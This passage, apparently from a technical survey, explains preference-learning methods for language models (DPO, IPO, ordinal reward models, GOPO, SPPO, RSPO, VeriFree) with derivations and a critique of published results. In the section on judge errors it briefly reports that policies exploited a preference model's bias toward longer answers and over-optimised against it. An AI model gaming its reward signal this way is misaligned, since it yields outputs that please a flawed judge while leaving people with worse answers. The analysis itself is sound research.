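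A simpler option is to split the ranking into pairs. *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. Annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and nine responses give 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them into the dataset as if they were independent. The team instead put all pairs from a prompt into one batch and averaged their losses. Starling, a later family of open models, used a loss based on Plackett-Luce rather than on pairs.

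### Direct Preference Optimization

DPO combines the two stages of the usual pipeline, fitting a reward model and training the policy against it, into one loss. Its derivation starts from the objective of the second stage:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first step is to find the policy that solves it. Define

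$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

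Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because there are far too many possible responses. The second step avoids this by taking logarithms and solving for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The third step substitutes this reward into the Bradley-Terry model, which depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in both rewards and cancels.

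The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained. With $h(x,y)$ as in KTO, the log-ratio of a response's probabilities under this policy and the reference model, the loss for a pair is

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with $\beta h$ in place of the score. The same substitution in the Plackett-Luce formula gives a version of DPO for full rankings.

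Each DPO update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a weight of $\sigma(\beta[h(x,y_l) - h(x,y_w)])$. The weight is 0.5 at the start of training and falls as $h(x,y_w)$ rises above $h(x,y_l)$. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weight. With it, DPO matched or beat PPO on summarisation and dialogue for models with up to 6 billion parameters, and needed no sampling during training. However, a fixed set of pairs cannot correct mistakes that the model starts making later.

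### When one response always wins

If people always prefer A to B, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward gap is infinite. Under DPO, the best-fitting policy therefore gives B zero probability. The constant $\beta$, which should limit how far the policy drifts, can't prevent this. A larger $\beta$ reduces the gap in $h$ needed for any given loss, but the best-fitting gap is still infinite.

In a 2023 paper, Azar and colleagues identified this problem and proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) as a remedy. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, explains the idea through a more general objective that maximises some increasing function of the probability of winning, minus the usual penalty. If the function is the log-odds, the solution matches DPO's under the Bradley-Terry model. IPO uses the probability itself, which cannot exceed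 1. Its loss for a pair is

$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

where $\tau$ plays the part of $\beta$. The loss pulls the gap towards a finite target and penalises overshooting it.

The table shows the odds of A over B that minimize each loss, assuming the reference model assigns A and B equal probability.

| Share of people who prefer A | DPO, $\beta = 1$ | DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | IPO, $\tau = 0.1$ |
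|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 58 | 2.7 |
| 75% | 3 | 59,049 | 12 |
| 90% | 9 | 3.5 billion | 55 |
| 100% | Infinite | Infinite | 148 |

The two constants scale different quantities, so the finite entries in the last two columns are not directly comparable. The bottom row matters most because most preference datasets contain only one judgement per pair, which makes a pair look unanimous even if 40% of people would disagree.

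A separate reward model is trained with the same loss, and its scores could also move apart without limit. But according to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), fitting a reward model is in practice an important source of regularisation, which DPO loses. The survey also describes a small synthetic experiment by Azar and colleagues in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

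IPO leaves another problem with DPO unsolved. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that both losses control only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. Suppose both responses start at 1%, and training takes the preferred one to 0.5% and the rejected one to 0.1%. The DPO loss falls, although the model has become less likely to write the preferred response and more likely to write responses that nobody has compared.

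### Graded preferences

Annotators can often say how strongly they prefer a response. The public datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 record preferences on a seven-point scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better), with 0 for a tie. Developers often discard this information. For Llama 3, for example, Meta collected four strengths of preference, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that in post-training Meta merged the top two and discarded the pairs with weaker preferences.

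Three older fixes change the Bradley-Terry loss by hand. With $\Delta = s_w - s_l$, they are:

| Fix | Loss | Example values, strongest preference first |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | $-\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$ | $m = 3, 2, 1, 0$ |
| Scaled loss | $-m \log \sigma(\Delta)$ | $m = 3, 2, 1$ |
| Soft labels | $-p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$ | $p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65$ |

With a margin, a stronger preference needs a larger reward gap to reach the same loss. Scaling gives stronger preferences more weight in the loss. Under both methods, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, even for a pair labelled "slightly better". With soft labels, the loss is lowest at a finite gap, $\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 2.9 for the strongest preference in the table and 0.6 for the weakest.

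Meta used the margin term for Llama 2, but Lambert notes that Meta dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale.

### Learning the thresholds

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that developers choose the numbers in all three fixes by intuition. They instead use ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Six thresholds divide the range of possible score gaps into seven intervals, one for each level of preference. Training fits the thresholds together with the scores.

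Let $\Delta$ now be the first response's score minus the second's. A level $z$ that lies between thresholds $\zeta_{\text{low}}$ and $\zeta_{\text{high}}$ has probability

$$P(z) = \sigma(\zeta_{\text{high}} - \Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_{\text{low}} - \Delta)$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the level that the annotator chose. For example, suppose the thresholds are −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the first response is two points ahead. The model then predicts "much better" with a probability of 27%, "better" with 35%, "slightly better" with 20%, a tie with 11%, and a preference for the second response with 8%.

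If the scores already put every pair in the right interval, scaling up all scores and thresholds by the same factor lowers the loss, so they can grow without limit, much as the gap does in DPO. A penalty on the squared thresholds prevents this. The best version of the method also makes the thresholds symmetric, so that "slightly better" and "slightly worse" are equally far from zero.

The team trained reward models from three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of the two HelpSteer datasets, and tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which measure how often a reward model prefers the better response. These are averages over the six combinations:

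| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Scaled loss | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Learned thresholds | 75.1% | 60.1% |
| Learned thresholds, symmetric | 78.5% | 63.8% |

The symmetric version had the highest average on both benchmarks, but it beat all three older fixes in only seven of the twelve comparisons. Learning the thresholds without symmetry did worse than using a margin. The experiments used one random seed, and the ranking of the older fixes changed between language models, so a lead of one or two points is weak evidence. The method still needs some manual tuning, because the best penalty strength varied by model and dataset.

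The evidence for the method is stronger when the goal is to predict how strong a preference is. On HelpSteer3 validation data, the symmetric version predicted the exact level about 55% of the time and came within one level about 85% of the time. On the 448-pair HelpSteer2 test set, the figures were 29.7% and 72.5%. For comparison, always guessing a tie would come within one level 43% of the time if all seven levels were equally common. When Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds to reward models already trained with the older fixes, those models came within one level only 37 to 49% of the time.

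Learned thresholds also work well when annotators use the scale differently. Shifting some or all labels by one level left the RewardBench average between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. Margins or soft labels with fixed values cannot adjust to such differences.

The same paper reports a much larger benefit for the severity of mistakes. A plain Bradley-Terry model made 433 errors on RewardBench and gave the worse response an average lead of 3.8 points in those cases. The symmetric method made 282 errors, with an average lead of 0.5. Unlike the drop in errors, the smaller lead may partly reflect a smaller scale, because the penalty on thresholds holds down all the symmetric method's scores and the plain model has no comparable restraint. Dividing each lead by the typical gap between that model's scores would give a fairer comparison.

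### Labels as shares of opinion

Liu, Pan and colleagues provide a theory for soft labels. They treat each label as a number $Z$ between 0 and 1, such as 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for a tie, and use it as $p$ in the soft-label loss. Their one assumption is that, for every pair of responses,

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] = P(y_1 \succ y_2)$$

The average label across annotators equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. This is called the "wisdom of the crowd", after a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

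Suppose 80% of the population prefers the first response. With only "better" and "worse" available, 80% of annotators should say "better", and the label has a variance of 0.16. If ties are also available, 60% could say "better" and 40% "tie", which still averages 0.8 but has a variance of only 0.06. Adding "slightly better" at 0.75 can reduce the variance to 0.01.

The soft-label loss is linear in the label, so its expected value depends only on the average label and is the same for all three scales. The finer scales only reduce the noise. The paper proves that any scale satisfying the assumption has a Rademacher complexity no higher than that of binary labels. Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of models can fit random noise, and a lower value gives a tighter bound on errors on new data.

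The assumption requires annotators to use each label to mean the probability assigned to it. If they say "slightly better" whenever about 60% of people would agree, a value of 0.75 overstates the preference, and collecting more labels won't correct the error. The proposed solution is to tell annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. They then have to estimate other people's preferences, which may be harder than reporting their own.

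The experiments don't test this part of the theory. The labels came from a 27-billion-parameter reward model, which supplied a probability for each pair, and the team sampled coarser labels from it in a way that satisfied the assumption by construction. Smaller reward models trained on these labels had the following average accuracy on RewardBench over five runs:

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
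|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding ties. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the differences were half a point or less. So finer labels help when their numbers are accurate, at least on unfamiliar data. Afsharrad and colleagues used hand-picked probabilities with human annotations, and their soft labels may have performed poorly because those probabilities were wrong.

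A second experiment kept the number of pairs fixed and varied the share of ties. Adding ties had an inconsistent effect on RewardBench accuracy but greatly reduced overconfidence, because tied pairs train the model to keep some gaps small and unanimous pairs do not. Without ties, the Gemma model's average loss, measured against the large model's probabilities, was 6.48, far worse than the 0.69 it would get by assigning each response in every pair a 50% probability. With 25% ties, the loss was 0.60.

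### Should training use only the ranking?

A reward model trained on plain comparisons learns which response is preferred, and the size of the gaps between its scores depends on how much annotators disagree, how long training lasts and how strongly the model is regularised. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, because any increasing function of the true reward is highest for the same response.

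This argument works best when the reward model picks one response from several samples, since only the order affects the choice. It is weaker for reinforcement learning, which maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Stretching the top of the scale keeps the order the same, but it gives rare excellent answers more weight relative to common decent ones and changes how much drift is worthwhile to produce them. Rankings alone also can't determine whether many small improvements outweigh one large loss.

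In reinforcement learning, the argument for discarding the gaps between rewards is instead that they are unreliable. Ranks give a cleaner signal if the gaps are mostly noise, but lose useful information if the gaps reflect real differences in strength of preference. Ranks should therefore help less with reward models trained on graded labels, as in ordinal regression, than with ordinary ones, though nobody seems to have tested this.

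### GOPO and its results

Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, or GOPO, applies the ranking argument to GRPO. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, keep GRPO's objective but replace the advantage with one that depends only on a response's rank $\rho_i$ in its group of $G$:

$$A_i = 2 - (\rho_i - 1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}$$

The best answer always gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the others get evenly spaced values in between. The table compares the two methods on three sets of scores for answers A to D.

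| Scores | GRPO advantages | GOPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 3, 2 | 1.31, 0.61, −0.79, −1.14 | 2, 0.67, −0.67, −2 |
| 10, 4, 3, 2 | 1.69, −0.24, −0.56, −0.88 | 2, 0.67, −0.67, −2 |
| 9, 2.02, 2.01, 2 | 1.73, −0.57, −0.58, −0.58 | 2, 0.67, −0.67, −2 |

As the first two rows show, two graders who agree on the order now have the same effect on training, even if they space their scores differently. In the third row, B, C and D are practically equal, but GOPO raises the probability of one and lowers that of the other two by different amounts. Its advantages also don't depend on whether any of the answers is good, so the best of four bad answers still gets an advantage of 2.

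Ranks limit the influence of outliers. If one response in a group of $G$ stands out and the rest have equal rewards, GRPO gives it an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 in a group of eight and 7.9 in a group of 64. Under GOPO, no advantage exceeds 2.

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts and to chat, sampling eight responses per prompt and scoring them with reward models. GPT-5 compared responses from the two methods at matching points in training, judging each pair on five criteria and choosing the winner by majority. The table shows GOPO's win rate, averaged over three sampling temperatures.

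| Model | Task | Average over training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Summaries | 55% | 56% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Chat | 51% | 52% |
| Qwen3-4B | Summaries | 53% | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B | Chat | 53% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | Summaries | 57% | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B | Chat | 53% | 57% |

GOPO is ahead in every row, usually by a modest amount. The paper also reports that GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many training steps and achieved higher scores earlier on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions that a program can check.

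### Better ranking or larger steps?

GOPO's advantages are also larger than GRPO's, which could explain some of these results. GRPO's normalisation makes the mean squared advantage exactly 1. For GOPO it is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i^2 = \frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

which is 1.71 for groups of eight. Choi and colleagues prove that, if the responses' contributions to the gradient are uncorrelated and equally variable, the expected squared noise in the gradient grows by the same factor. The typical advantage is therefore $\sqrt{1.71} \approx 1.31$ times as large. When the eight scores happen to be evenly spaced, GOPO's advantages are exactly 1.31 times GRPO's, and using ranks changes nothing except the size of the update.

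With plain gradient descent, the larger advantages would act like a 31% higher learning rate and a weaker penalty for drift. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each update and largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient, so the larger advantages would mainly weaken the penalty relative to the reward. Either way, we would expect the model to move away from its starting point faster, and the measured divergence does rise faster under GOPO. The paper links this to the larger gradients.

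The experiments do not rule out this explanation. The paper reports a single learning rate and doesn't describe trying others. Its main comparisons train both methods for the same number of steps rather than until their policies have moved equally far. For the two larger models, the team chose when to stop training based on how far the GOPO policy had drifted, and GRPO stopped at the same step whether or not it had moved as far.

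The early GOPO checkpoint that matched GRPO's final validation reward won only 50 to 53% of the time against the final GRPO model, as we would expect if the two methods followed similar paths at different speeds. But a pure difference in speed should fade once the slower method catches up, and GOPO's lead in summaries lasted to the end of training for the smallest and largest models. GRPO may not have caught up by then.

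A direct test would divide GOPO's advantages by 1.31, tune the learning rate separately for each method, and compare the models at equal divergence from the starting point. If GOPO still led, that would be much better evidence that the ranks themselves help.

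## Probability of winning a comparison as a reward

GOPO uses only the order of the responses, so an answer that narrowly beats the next one can get the same advantage as an answer that wins every time. A win probability distinguishes these cases. It is the chance that a judge drawn at random from some population prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ for prompt $x$, written $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$.

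A single comparison gives only a noisy estimate of this probability. If people prefer A to B 70% of the time, B will still win about three comparisons in ten. It takes about 84 comparisons to estimate the 70% with a standard error of five percentage points.

Reinforcement learning needs one number per response, and a win probability belongs to a pair. The usual solution is to average over the opponents that the current policy would write:

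$$P(y \succ \pi \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

Averaging over $y$ as well gives the probability that one policy beats another. A policy beats itself half the time, so the average reward stays at 0.5 however much the model improves. Like a rank, a win probability therefore does not measure absolute quality.

### Circular preferences

The Bradley-Terry model also produces win probabilities, but it assumes that each response has one fixed score. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. A 70% win rate corresponds to a score gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. The first two results therefore put A 1.69 above C, which implies that A wins 84% of their comparisons, but it wins only 30%. With equally many comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting scores are all equal, and the model predicts 50% for every pair. A separate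 win probability for each pair can represent the cycle exactly, because these probabilities don't have to be consistent with a single set of scores.

A sensible judge's preferences can form a cycle. Suppose A is the shortest and least accurate of three answers, C is the longest and most accurate, and B is between them in both length and accuracy. If the difference in accuracy is obvious only between A and C, a judge who picks the more accurate answer when the difference is obvious, and the shorter one otherwise, will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A group's majority preferences can also form a cycle even when every member has a consistent ranking, but the three majorities cannot all exceed two-thirds.

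*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) cites two pieces of evidence that preference cycles matter. In 1969 Amos Tversky observed such cycles in people's choices, and in 2023 Munos and colleagues found that a language model predicted preferences more accurately when it compared two responses directly than when it scored them with a Bradley-Terry model. The second result could also arise because a model that sees both responses can compare their details. Neither result shows how common strong cycles are among real chatbot answers.

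### A policy that no other policy beats

In a cycle there is no best response, but there is still a best policy in the following sense:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This approach treats training as a game between two policies, each trying to win comparisons against the other. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, a policy that always writes A loses 70% of the time to one that always writes C, while a policy that writes A, B and C equally often wins exactly half its comparisons against any opponent.

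If one response beats every other more than half the time, the equilibrium is to write that response every time, even if it wins only 51% of comparisons. This is a questionable aim when 51% of judges slightly prefer that response and the other 49% find it useless. Win probabilities measure how many judges prefer a response, but not how strongly they prefer it.

### One round of SPPO

The two methods that Yang and colleagues list as probability-based both look for such an equilibrium by self-play, in which the model competes against its own recent outputs. Wu and colleagues call theirs Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO). In theory, each round multiplies the probability of every response by an amount that depends on how often it wins:

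$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the policy at the start of the round, $\eta$ sets the size of the step and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives a target for the log-ratio of new to old probability, $\eta P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \log Z(x)$. DPO removes its own $Z(x)$ by subtracting one response's equation from another's. SPPO instead replaces $\log Z(x)$ with $\eta/2$ and fits each response separately with a squared loss:

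$$L_{\mathrm{SPPO}} = \Big(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\big[P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big]\Big)^2$$

A response that wins more than half the time has a positive target and becomes more likely, and one that wins less than half the time becomes less likely. Suppose the policy writes the three circular responses with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A's win probability is then $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.54$. With $\eta = 1$, one update gives:

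| Response | Probability before | Win probability | Target log-ratio | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.54 | +0.04 | 62.3% |
| B | 30% | 0.40 | −0.10 | 27.1% |
| C | 10% | 0.56 | +0.06 | 10.6% |

C has the highest win probability because it beats A, which the policy writes most often. As C becomes more common, B's win probability will rise. The reward for a given response therefore changes during training, which doesn't happen with a fixed verifier or reward model.

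If one response always beats the other, SPPO sets a positive target for the winner and a negative one for the loser, whereas DPO and IPO control only the gap between the two.

Wu and colleagues set $\eta$ to 1,000 in their experiments. A win probability of 0.7 then gives a target of 200, which would make the response $e^{200}$ times as likely. Training stops far short of this, so the target mainly determines the direction and size of the update to the response's probability. At the start of a round, the gradient is, up to a constant factor, a policy gradient with the win probability as the reward and one half as the baseline.

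Using $\eta/2$ for $\log Z(x)$ is exact, for a large number of responses, if each response has a probability of 1/2 of winning every comparison. If the responses have a strict order and $\eta$ is 1,000, $\log Z(x)$ is about 993, almost twice the 500 that $\eta/2$ gives. Wu and colleagues argue that the constant acts as a baseline and needn't be exact.

The convergence guarantee covers the average of the policies from all rounds. Using that average in practice would mean picking one round's model at random for each answer. The latest policy may not converge. In the circular example, every exact update moves it slightly further from the even mix in Kullback-Leibler divergence.

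### What RSPO adds

SPPO compares the new policy only with the policy from the previous round, so nothing stops small changes from adding up over many rounds. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, add a penalty for drifting from the original reference model:

$$L_{\mathrm{RSPO}} = L_{\mathrm{SPPO}} + \lambda R(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The function $R$ can be the usual reverse KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It can also be forward KL, which swaps the two policies and penalises the model for assigning low probability to responses that the reference model would write. A mixture of the two divergences is also possible.

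The penalty changes the equilibrium as well as the path towards it. Suppose the reference model writes A and B equally often and people prefer A 51% of the time. Without a penalty, the equilibrium policy always writes A. With a reverse KL penalty of strength $\tau = 0.1$ in the game, it writes A only 52.5% of the time. The same odds minimise the IPO loss, and they depend on the size of the majority.

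Tang and colleagues also prove that the latest policy converges to this new equilibrium, which removes the need to average over rounds. The proof requires $\eta$ to be no larger than the penalty weight. Their main results use penalty weights of 0.1 to 0.5, so if they kept SPPO's default of 1,000 for $\eta$, the proof doesn't cover their experiments.

### Results on AlpacaEval

SPPO's results from 2024 are still useful for comparing methods, although the models it trained and the GPT-4 Turbo model it measured them against are far behind current ones. On AlpacaEval 2, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's own. The length-controlled win rates below correct for the judge's tendency to favour long answers.

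| Starting model | Before training | SPPO | RSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 17.1% | 28.5% | 35.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.9% | 38.8% | 43.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | – | 50.5% | 51.8% |

Both methods used three rounds of training on prompts from a public set of about 60,000. For Mistral-7B, Wu and colleagues also ran DPO and IPO for three rounds with the same preference model. DPO peaked at 24.2% and IPO at 23.8%, and a separately published model trained with repeated DPO scored 26.4%. SPPO's advantage was smaller on some other tests. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, SPPO training raised the average score from 7.51 to 7.59 out of 10.

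These comparisons don't isolate the value of using a probability, because SPPO's loss also differs from the others in form. In one ablation, estimating each win probability from just the best and worst responses, instead of all five, lowered the final score from 28.5% to 28.3%, which suggests that the precision of the probability matters little.

RSPO's gains for Mistral and Llama are large enough to take seriously, but Gemma's gain of 1.3 points is small for a test with 805 prompts. Tang and colleagues tuned the type and strength of the penalty for each model, and the result is sensitive to this choice. For Mistral, reducing the weight on forward KL from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the score from 35.4% to 32.2%.

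It is also unclear why the penalty works. We would expect it to keep answers close in length to the reference model's, but a stronger reverse KL penalty made them longer. Llama's answers averaged 2,504 characters with RSPO and 2,066 with SPPO, compared with 1,899 before training. The penalty did seem to preserve variety, at least for Mistral. Its answers to the same prompt overlapped less after RSPO with reverse KL (an overlap score of 0.691) than after SPPO (0.758).

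### Judge calls and judge errors

People can't compare every new response with every other, so both methods use a preference model. Their main one, PairRM, has only 0.4 billion parameters. It reads two responses together and returns a relative score, which a logistic function turns into a probability. These scores don't have to add up across pairs, so PairRM can represent preference cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

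For each prompt, SPPO samples five responses and estimates each one's win probability by averaging over all five, counting a response as 50% against itself. It then trains on only the best and the worst. Five responses form 10 pairs, so a round with 20,000 prompts needs 200,000 comparisons, or twice as many if the judge sees each pair in both orders. A reward model that scores responses separately would need 100,000 calls. The difference grows quickly with the number of responses, and 64 responses form 2,016 pairs. Comparing every pair is practical with a model as small as PairRM but would take a lot of compute with a large judge that reasons before answering. The ablation with two responses didn't show a saving in comparisons, because the team still used all five to find the best and the worst.

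Errors in the preference model become part of the training target. If two answers are equally good but PairRM gives the longer one a 55% chance of winning, training treats it like an answer that people prefer 55% of the time. Later rounds then sample from a policy that has already learned from the error. Wu and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence of this. With PairRM as the judge, the final IPO model beat the final SPPO model, although it scored 8.5 points lower on AlpacaEval. Its answers were 28% longer, and Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO exploited PairRM's bias toward longer answers.

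SPPO may have the same problem if it runs for longer. Tang and colleagues repeated it on Mistral-7B for nine rounds:

| Round | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4% | 1,802 |
| 3 | 29.2% | 2,051 |
| 5 | 27.9% | 2,301 |
| 7 | 25.5% | 2,471 |
| 8 | 22.9% | 2,691 |
| 9 | 24.5% | 3,402 |

They attribute the decline to over-optimisation against an inaccurate preference model, and the increasing length of the responses supports this. Training for nine rounds also reused prompts that were used only once in the original three rounds, so overfitting may have contributed. The penalty reduced the decline in a five-round comparison. Llama-3-8B did about as well with RSPO and PairRM as with SPPO and an 8-billion-parameter preference model, which suggests that limiting drift can partly make up for a weaker preference model.

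Yang and colleagues' definition of this reward type requires calibration, but neither paper tests whether PairRM's probabilities are calibrated. *S-SPPO* (2026), a later variant, describes the distance of SPPO's win probability from one half as uncalibrated, and adjusts that distance according to how similar in meaning the winning and losing responses are. This may give more sensible targets for near-identical answers, but testing whether the probabilities are right requires comparing them with real choices.

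### Distributions over quality levels

A reward model can also assign probabilities to the possible quality levels of a single response. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask a language model to rate a response from 1 to 9 and read off the probability it gives each digit. Rescaled to sum to one, these nine probabilities form a distribution over quality levels. They call this an Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model.

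Training needs only comparisons. Let $p_w(s)$ and $p_l(s)$ be the probabilities of rating $s$ for the preferred and rejected responses. If the two ratings are independent draws, the chance that the preferred response gets the higher one is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_w(s) \sum_{s' < s} p_l(s')$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. For example, suppose the preferred response has probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for ratings of 7, 8 and 9, and the rejected one has 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for ratings of 6, 7 and 8. The preferred response rates higher with a probability of 0.76, the two tie with a probability of 0.20, and the rejected one rates higher with a probability of 0.04. Ties count against the model, so training pushes the two distributions apart. With continuous ratings whose difference follows a logistic distribution of fixed width, the same approach reduces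 to the Bradley-Terry model.

The distribution can express things that a single score can't. A wide one indicates uncertainty, and one with two peaks can represent disagreement between annotators. It can even represent mild cycles. Suppose A is equally likely to get 2, 4 or 9, B to get 1, 6 or 8, and C to get 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of 5/9. (A 70% cycle is out of reach, because three independent ratings can't produce one stronger than about 62%.)

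The reward in the experiments is a scalar, the average rating, which loses most of the information in the distribution. In the example, all three responses get 5. Using the most likely rating instead lowered benchmark accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5% because it produced many ties. Chen and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the average, but leave this for future work.

As with Bradley-Terry scores, comparisons can't determine where ratings fall on the scale. To anchor them, the team labelled responses as bad, normal or good and trained the model to put its probability on ratings of 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9 respectively. For general data, the labels were based on scores from GPT-4o. The team then checked responses to maths and coding problems against the known results and relabelled the incorrect ones as bad.

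The anchored ratings are easier to interpret than Bradley-Terry scores. A Bradley-Terry model gave a correct solution to a geometry problem 0.03 and an incorrect one −2.70, but you can't tell from those scores whether either solution was right. The anchored model gave them 8.06 and 3.13.

Chen and colleagues did test calibration, using the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. They added up the probabilities within each of the three quality bands and compared them with labels that GPT-4o and people had verified on RewardBench:

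| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| Trained on comparisons | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| Trained with quality labels as well | 90.9% | 5.2% |

This is good evidence that the bands became more reliable. However, GPT-4o helped produce both the training labels and the test labels, which may make the last model look better than it is. The test doesn't cover the nine separate ratings or the probability that one response beats another.

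Better calibration didn't always mean better ranking. The 32-billion-parameter model trained only on comparisons ranked responses 1.1 to 2.1% more accurately than a Bradley-Terry model built on the same base. Adding the quality labels lowered its accuracy at choosing the better response on RewardBench from 91.3% to 88.9%, but raised it from 66.1% to 67.3% on a benchmark of checkable answers. Labels from human experts gave a clearer gain on role-playing dialogues, from 68.1% to 70.2%. Training took about as long as for the Bradley-Terry model. The paper doesn't test whether a policy trained with these rewards would give better answers.

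## Probability of a reference answer or of a verdict as a reward

SPPO, RSPO and the rating distributions of Chen and colleagues all need a model that has learned to judge responses. When the training data contain a reference answer, the policy can supply a probability itself. It writes out its reasoning, and the reward is the probability it then assigns to the reference answer. Other methods use the probability of a judge's verdict, or reward the model for being confident without a reference answer.

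### Scoring reasoning by the answer it leads to

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their method VeriFree. For a prompt $x$ with reference answer $y^*$, it works as follows:

1. The model samples a reasoning text $z$ and stops where its own answer would begin.
2. The training program appends $y^*$.
3. The model reads the combined text in a single pass, which gives the probability of each token of $y^*$ given everything before it.
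4. The product of these probabilities, $\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$, is the reward for $z$.

This product equals the average of a familiar binary reward. Suppose the model samples an answer $y$ after its reasoning and gets 1 if $y$ is identical to $y^*$ and 0 otherwise. For a given reasoning text, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\}\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\} = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

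VeriFree therefore has the same objective as an exact-match check but avoids the noise of sampling an answer. For example, suppose a model is equally likely to produce three reasoning texts, after which it writes the reference answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The 0/1 reward then has a variance of 0.25. VeriFree removes the 0.14 that comes from sampling the answer, leaving the 0.11 that comes from differences between the reasoning texts. Zhou and colleagues prove that averaging over answers in this way never increases the variance of the gradient estimate.

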